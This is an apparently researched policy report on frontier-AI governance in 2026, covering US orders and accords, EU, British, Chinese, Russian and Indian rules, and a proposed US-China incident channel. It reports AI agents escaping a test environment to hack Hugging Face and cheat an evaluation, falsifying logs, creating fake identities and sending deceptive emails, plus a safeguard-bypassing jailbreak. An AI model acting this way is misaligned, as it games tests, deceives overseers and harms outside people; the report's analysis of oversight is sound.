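China's draft export controls of October 2026 had an American precedent. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company took both offline for everyone. The administration that issued the order had begun by repealing its predecessor's AI rules. It now treats some frontier risks much more seriously than in early 2025, but it has created hardly any binding duties. The European Union has created many binding duties but has few frontier developers of its own to apply them to.

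### From the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven companies, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An executive order in October made some of these commitments compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Three years later, China's ministries chose the same figure as one trigger for an export licence.

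Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interprets the repeal as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race that the United States had to win, and encouraged open-weight models. But it also directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it supported research on controlling AI systems. The dangers that concerned the government had changed less than its politics, but developers no longer had a duty to report on them.

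### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos made one of those dangers immediate because of its skill at hacking. The company tightly limited access for fear of cyberattacks, according to an AP report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

The White House planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, then called off the ceremony. Trump said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90 in the original (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

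McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then choose whether to offer them for review. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licence or permit for AI models. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

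Commentators still saw the order as a change. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, and the title of Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, makes a stronger claim. These descriptions are fair when the order is compared with the policy of early 2025. But it is weaker than the Biden order, because reporting is optional, and narrower, because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The cyber focus and the timing suggest that Mythos was a main cause of the order. The official summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes its purpose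 more generally as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and keeping the American lead.

The administration showed the resulting framework to leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. Companies hand over a version close to launch, and their own employees may have only limited access to it during the review. If that last detail is right, the framework limits the use of a powerful model inside the company that trained it, which China's registration rules do not address. The limit would last at most 30 days and apply only if the company agreed.

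Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and Nolan notes that these include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Critics with differing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge.

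### Eighteen days of export control

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. On 12 June it told the company that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies as the legal basis. No foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

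Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Officials worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cyber tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It still disabled both models for all customers, without trying to sort them by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the directive on 30 June after a review.

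The US government made one of its leading developers give up sales for 18 days over a frontier risk, which is better evidence of concern than a speech. But officials thought the model's safeguards were defective and still let Americans use it, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The directive was therefore aimed more at foreign access to a dangerous capability than at the capability itself.

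China's October draft would control the transfer of model weights but leave hosted services open to foreigners. Washington did almost the opposite when it cut off the hosted service of a company that had never published its weights. Both governments describe these steps as protection against dangerous AI, and both chose a kind of law designed to keep technology from foreigners.

### The Hugging Face attack and the September accord

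The June measures addressed people misusing a model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the evaluation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in a software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and handed over work.

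Nolan reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models, too, had breached outside systems during tests. In Meta's case, the testing contractor Irregular blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access and said the model had not escaped a sandbox. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but a model that breaks into an outside system because of a misconfiguration has still done something its developer did not intend.

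Within three months, this kind of failure had entered federal policy. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
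- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that companies are also to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. It adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The clause on unintended access closely matches the July attack, which very probably prompted it.

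*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Vice President Vance presented it as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Biden used a similar method in July 2023. Four companies signed both times, while Amazon and Microsoft signed only in 2023. An order Trump signed the same day as the new accord tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) finds that the order places no obligations on private parties, although it also starts work on a new legal definition that could matter if Congress adopted it.

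Trump then created a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but they have not named a penalty for it.

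The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is new and important because it puts loss of control on a federal agenda alongside misuse. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

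On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement as saying that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same January date. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports from the same statement that they are also to announce a timetable for the technical controls by the end of December. Outsiders will therefore soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but none of the published terms gives an auditor the power to delay a release.

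Trump still opposes slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In response, Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead. His administration now asks companies to watch for models that act on their own, but it rejects a slowdown, the most obvious way to gain time to understand them.

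### Complaints about distillation

American policy towards Chinese models is based largely on a different complaint, about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. In late July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of building a sophisticated internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies on the Entity List cannot receive American technology without a licence.

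Observers disagree about how much of K3's performance came from distillation. Uren cites two doubters, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would gain from a crackdown. He also repeats a claim from a source close to the administration that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

Kratsios and Bessent described the copying as theft, though they could also have made a safety argument, since a company that copies a model's skills may not copy its safeguards. A Chinese model trained without American outputs would be just as useful to a hacker, and adding a company to the Entity List would not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Uren opposes an outright ban for a practical reason, citing Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack.

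### Binding duties in the states

American developers' legal duties on frontier risk come from state law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office. It defines catastrophic risk to include help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also give the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

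These laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June on a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. For now, California's rules apply to most of the country's leading laboratories, so a foreign government that looked only at federal law would underestimate what American law requires.

### The European Union's duties on general-purpose models

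The EU has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

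A code of practice turns these general duties into procedures. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must still meet the duties another way. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: CBRN misuse, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three match dangers that TC260 describes in its frameworks.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a site that the Future of Life Institute runs, explains how a release works under the code. The company first writes a safety and security framework with measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which no model has yet reached, and forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text without redactions. The company then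 runs lighter tests at set points during the model's life, which can include stages of development, and a full assessment before launch.

The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error in case, for example, the tests missed some of the model's capabilities. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It must send the AI Office a report on the model before release, and afterwards give independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. It has two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure.

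China's national rules contain no such sequence. The European sequence has a similar weakness to China's ethics reviews, because the developer writes its own criteria and judges its own model. But in Europe a regulator sees the developer's reasoning and, since 2 August 2026, can act on it. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them.

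The law applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. By October 2026 the largest released Chinese model was at about twice the European threshold for systemic risk. Releasing it as open source would not exempt it, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Europe can therefore require a Chinese laboratory to test its models for loss of control, even though China does not. The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

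Europe's strictness is weaker evidence than it seems that governments will restrain AI when doing so hurts their own interests. Mistral is the only EU-based company in the Future of Life Institute's index, so most of the burden falls on American and Chinese firms. Europeans do lose out if those firms launch products late in Europe or not at all, but no European government has had to stop a leading domestic company from developing frontier AI.

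### Britain's tests without a law

Britain has strong testers but no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for signs that they could escape human control. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before a release, but it cannot block a launch. Its influence comes from the quality of its tests, which persuades American officials and companies to share models and run joint evaluations.

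The institute has also found such tests hard to contain. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers of real software, and sent deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Nolan reports that the testers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets, and that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

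In July 2024 the British government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but no such law has followed. British ministers have identified much the same dangers as the EU but have not imposed the same legal duties.

### Russia and India

There is little evidence of how Russia sees these risks, and its official texts are mostly about development and technological independence. The national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and amended in February 2024, includes a safety principle against deliberately using AI to harm people and in favour of minimising harmful consequences, but it sets no test for advanced models. An AI ethics code that Russian companies and institutes launched with government support in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, has a passage on recursive self-improvement. The passage recommends that developers cooperate to identify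 and prevent threats from "strong" AI, and calls for the state to control the use of such AI. But signing the code is voluntary, and a passage written in 2021 is poor evidence of what the Kremlin thinks after Mythos.

India's November 2025 AI governance guidelines list loss of control among the risks, rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and include "Innovation over Restraint" among their principles. Like China, India has built its AI safety institute as a network of existing institutions. It hosted the February 2026 summit, whose declaration emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk considers close to the Trump administration's views. Because many countries negotiated the declaration, it is only a rough guide to India's own preferences, though it fits the guidelines well.

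In December 2023, 152 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia and India were among the four that voted against it, and China abstained.

### The powers compared

The table shows the strongest measure known for each power and risk. American entries cover only federal measures. A "voluntary measure" includes official guidance and tests that companies join by choice. Content rules count even if they were not written for AI. Two Russian cells are marked "not established" because there is not enough evidence to support an entry, though Russia may still have a position.

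| Power | Loss of control | CBRN misuse | Cyberattack | Content and social order | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary measure | Voluntary measure | Voluntary measure; binding order on one company, June 2026 | Binding duty, narrow | Binding duty on the armed forces |
| European Union | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Binding duty | Official statement |
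| Britain | Voluntary measure | Voluntary measure | Voluntary measure | Binding duty | Binding duty on the armed forces |
| China | Voluntary measure; binding ethics review covers user control | Voluntary measure | Voluntary measure; export ban proposed | Binding duty | Official statement |
| Russia | Voluntary measure | Not established | Not established | Binding duty | Official statement |
| India | Official statement | Official statement | Official statement | Binding duty | Official statement |

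Identical entries can stand for very different measures. The narrow American duty on content requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, while China's rules cover political speech. India's entries on CBRN misuse and cyberattacks are based on its signing of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments expressed particular concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity. In the military column, the American and British duties come from internal directives of 2023 and 2024. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so the EU's entry is based on the European Parliament's 2018 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

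On the three frontier risks, the United States and China are closer to each other than either is to the EU, because both rely on voluntary measures. Six American companies have accepted public deadlines that journalists can check, while China's TC260 advises the whole industry and lets companies decide how far to follow its advice. Cyberattack is the only one of these risks on which both governments have used or proposed compulsory measures, and it is the one where it is easiest to imagine a rival gaining an advantage.

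## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They have not published any joint limit on what developers in either country may build or release.

### From Woodside to Busan

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. China listed a government dialogue on AI among the results of the meeting, along with cooperation against drugs and renewed military contacts.

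The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued for the United Nations as the main channel for global governance.

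Six months later, on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts, which makes it the best-documented agreement on AI between the two countries. Washington had already adopted the principle as policy, so only China's agreement was new. The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret radar signals, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response to a leader with a few minutes to choose. The two governments did not set up a way to check compliance.

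The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office, and the new administration did not schedule one. Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. China's account listed AI among several fields where the two countries could cooperate, while the White House's fact sheet covered trade, rare earths and fentanyl. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, AI Safety in China describes the whole period after Geneva as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

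### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three main achievements of the visit.

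Bessent was also more specific about the aim, which was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Pursuing that aim seriously would affect China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. His phrases could cover almost any safety measure and didn't commit China to restricting anything.

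Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.

### He Lifeng and Bessent

The first session took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce as calling it the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Officials had already met once in Geneva, outside that mechanism. National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leaders.

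Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. He and Bessent are more senior and can reach their presidents quickly, which probably helps explain why the second attempt produced an agreement within days. But neither man's office tests AI models or responds to cyberattacks. The arrangement also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chip controls, where either side may be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

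According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), Bessent told reporters that the two sides wanted a formal channel, including an emergency hotline, and a shared understanding of major risks such as runaway agents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The agenda was broader than in May, when Bessent spoke mainly of non-state actors and OpenAI's agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

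### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The White House released a fact sheet on the summit late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published a list of outcomes the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American claim about terminology comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

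| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

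Apart from the vocabulary, the two accounts match closely, far more so than after Geneva. Neither passage defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline for opening the channel.

The disagreement over Trump's preferred term is odd but not very important. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites only the White House for the claim that Xi had accepted the term. Chinese officials continued to say "AI". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which is polite but does not oblige Chinese officials to use it.

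Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Under that definition, the channel described in the American text would cover no existing model. Both governments evidently mean ordinary AI, so the mismatch is unlikely to stop a warning, but it could cause more trouble if they had to agree on a legal text in two languages.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work is separate from the AI channel, but the two would overlap if an AI system disrupted a military network.

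American officials soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

### What Bessent promised in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command.

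The part about testing is new and potentially the most useful. American and Chinese institutes both test for cyber misuse and deception, and they could compare methods without revealing any model's weights. But Bessent spoke of exchanging practices and did not propose common tests or a requirement to use them.

He was less definite about the channel. The governments had agreed in September to establish it, and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported in November that they were still doing so. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. There is no public evidence that anyone had used or tested it by early December. The governments could have opened it quietly, but it would be of little use unless companies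 and emergency teams knew about it.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met on 19 November. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

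According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the American account had not yet been released.

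The next day Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AI should also not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

This goes further than the nuclear statement of 2024, because most major military operations do not involve nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent may have been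 describing a separate part of the conversation, or he may have read a military meaning into the sentence about human control that Xi uses in many speeches.

The terms are also vague. Human involvement could mean approving a whole campaign or approving every strike, and approving every strike would slow an AI-assisted force far more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

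In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both favoured moderate safety rules and had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These remarks are compatible if he meant rules that the two governments choose for themselves and apply at home. But he did not name any rules, and no text of the guardrails is public.

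### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in or by November. The only specific date comes from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), which reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It also reported that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person, within the trade mechanism.

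No known public report confirms that the meeting happened, names who attended or describes a result. It may have taken place without publicity, since the September session became public largely because a summit followed it. The governments may have postponed it after the new chip rules, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen, where Bessent was present, as the promised exchange. The last explanation fits badly with *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin five days after the presidents met, which still described the next dialogue as due in November.

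The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Announcing a date for another round of talks, or naming a contact office, would be better evidence of progress there than another statement about human control.

### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn another about a serious AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents.

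Neither country has a complete system for reporting AI incidents. The American task force has named no penalty for failing to report, and California's compulsory reports go to a state office. TC260's emergency guidelines are voluntary and don't clearly cover an AI agent that escapes from a test. Even a strict duty to report would not catch every incident, because a company may not know that its agents caused one. OpenAI says it took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

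The two sides then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, for example if an accidental AI-driven attack closed a hospital. In September the Americans proposed using a threat to national security as the threshold, which each government would probably interpret for itself.

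Triolo's threshold is easy to apply, because investigators can usually establish whether an agent entered a system without permission, but it might also produce constant notices, many about trivial intrusions. Chan's would keep the channel free for emergencies, but a warning might arrive after the harm. An agent found inside a power company's network before it had damaged anything would meet Triolo's threshold and possibly the American one, but not Chan's.

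In a practical two-level system, technical teams could exchange routine notices about unauthorised access, while senior officials would handle actual or likely serious harm. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson also distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that anything affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

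Some events would not fit any of these definitions. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. An AI discovery that threatened common encryption would raise a similar problem. It would affect both countries although no system had malfunctioned, and the government that learned of it first would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that on 3 December American officials and companies restated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography were not an immediate, general threat to security.

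Someone must also be available to answer the channel at any hour. Triolo thinks it needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or a new regulatory body. The United States could choose CAISI, which has expertise in models, or the federal cybersecurity agency, which deals with intrusions. China could use its national cyber-emergency centre. The CAC has more authority over AI companies, but American companies might worry about what an internet censor would do with their data. The chosen offices will need permission to send a first notice without waiting for a vice premier or a cabinet secretary.

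Finally, a notice can reveal secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do, which flaw it used, or how the sender detected it. The receiver might use an unrepaired flaw for its own hacking. Triolo thinks a channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to omit model details and to use information about flaws only for repairs. Such a promise would be hard to verify, so the sender would have to assume that anything in the notice might reach the other side's intelligence services.

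### One notice, from detection to reply

Suppose the Chinese company behind Lantern, the imaginary chatbot from the earlier registration example, is testing an unreleased agent that can write and run programs. The agent runs short of computing power. It finds a gap in the test environment, reaches the internet and takes over servers belonging to a hospital group in Ohio. The group's appointment system then fails.

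Suppose an engineer notices unusual traffic, cuts the connection and saves the records, and the company reports the incident to a Chinese emergency office two hours later. Today, a company might hesitate to report because it has no clear rule to follow and fears punishment. An incentive such as lighter penalties for prompt reports would help.

The emergency office checks the case against the agreed threshold. The agent entered a foreign system without permission and disrupted medical services, so the case would meet both Triolo's and Chan's tests. Six hours after detection, the office sends this notice:

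- An AI agent under test in China entered computers at the listed American addresses at the listed times.
- No person instructed it to do so, and the developer has stopped it.
- The developer does not know whether it copied patient data or left programs behind.
- A named technical contact can describe the flaw it used, for repair only.

The notice leaves out the model's design and test scores. The American duty officer acknowledges the notice within an hour but does not yet accept the explanation. The cybersecurity agency calls the hospital group, compares the addresses with its records and confirms that the traffic stopped when the Chinese office said it did.

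The Americans reply 14 hours after detection. They confirm the intrusion, report one program that was still running, ask for the agent's saved records, and say they are provisionally treating the event as an accident. The two offices agree to exchange a fuller report within 30 days.

The notice makes an accident more believable, though it cannot prove that the intrusion was one. A state running a secret operation would not normally hand over its addresses and methods while the operation was still useful, but it might do so after the operation had failed, and blame an AI. Whether the first few notices were believed would therefore depend heavily on evidence the receiver could check independently. An agent's own records may not be enough, since the logs in the Hugging Face case were falsified.

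Without a channel, the hospital group might find the intrusion first and trace it to China. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that it is unclear how either government would then persuade the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### What the experts propose

Chinese scholars published several proposals around the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI emergencies, talks on terminology, and communication about incidents. She had already warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack. Within six months the governments had agreed to communicate about incidents, and Bessent had endorsed a version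 of the exchanges on safety evaluation.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the nuclear statement, and he wants China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems unrealistic, and suggests agreeing on red lines for its use. Such red lines would address the statement's main weakness, which is that it doesn't cover AI that shapes a human's decision. Britain and France should find it fairly easy to join a statement about human control, but detailed red lines would be much harder to agree on because all these countries keep their command systems secret.

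Sun also suggests cooperation on deepfakes, employment, climate change and public health. Those may be good subjects for other talks, but Washington and Beijing have not yet named a contact office for their AI dialogue, and it would probably achieve less if it covered them all.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more explicit about China's conditions. She proposes exchanges on incidents, model evaluation and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific contacts. That condition conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, which would be difficult without some limits on open release. Her third condition is that the two powers should not turn AI governance into a closed club.

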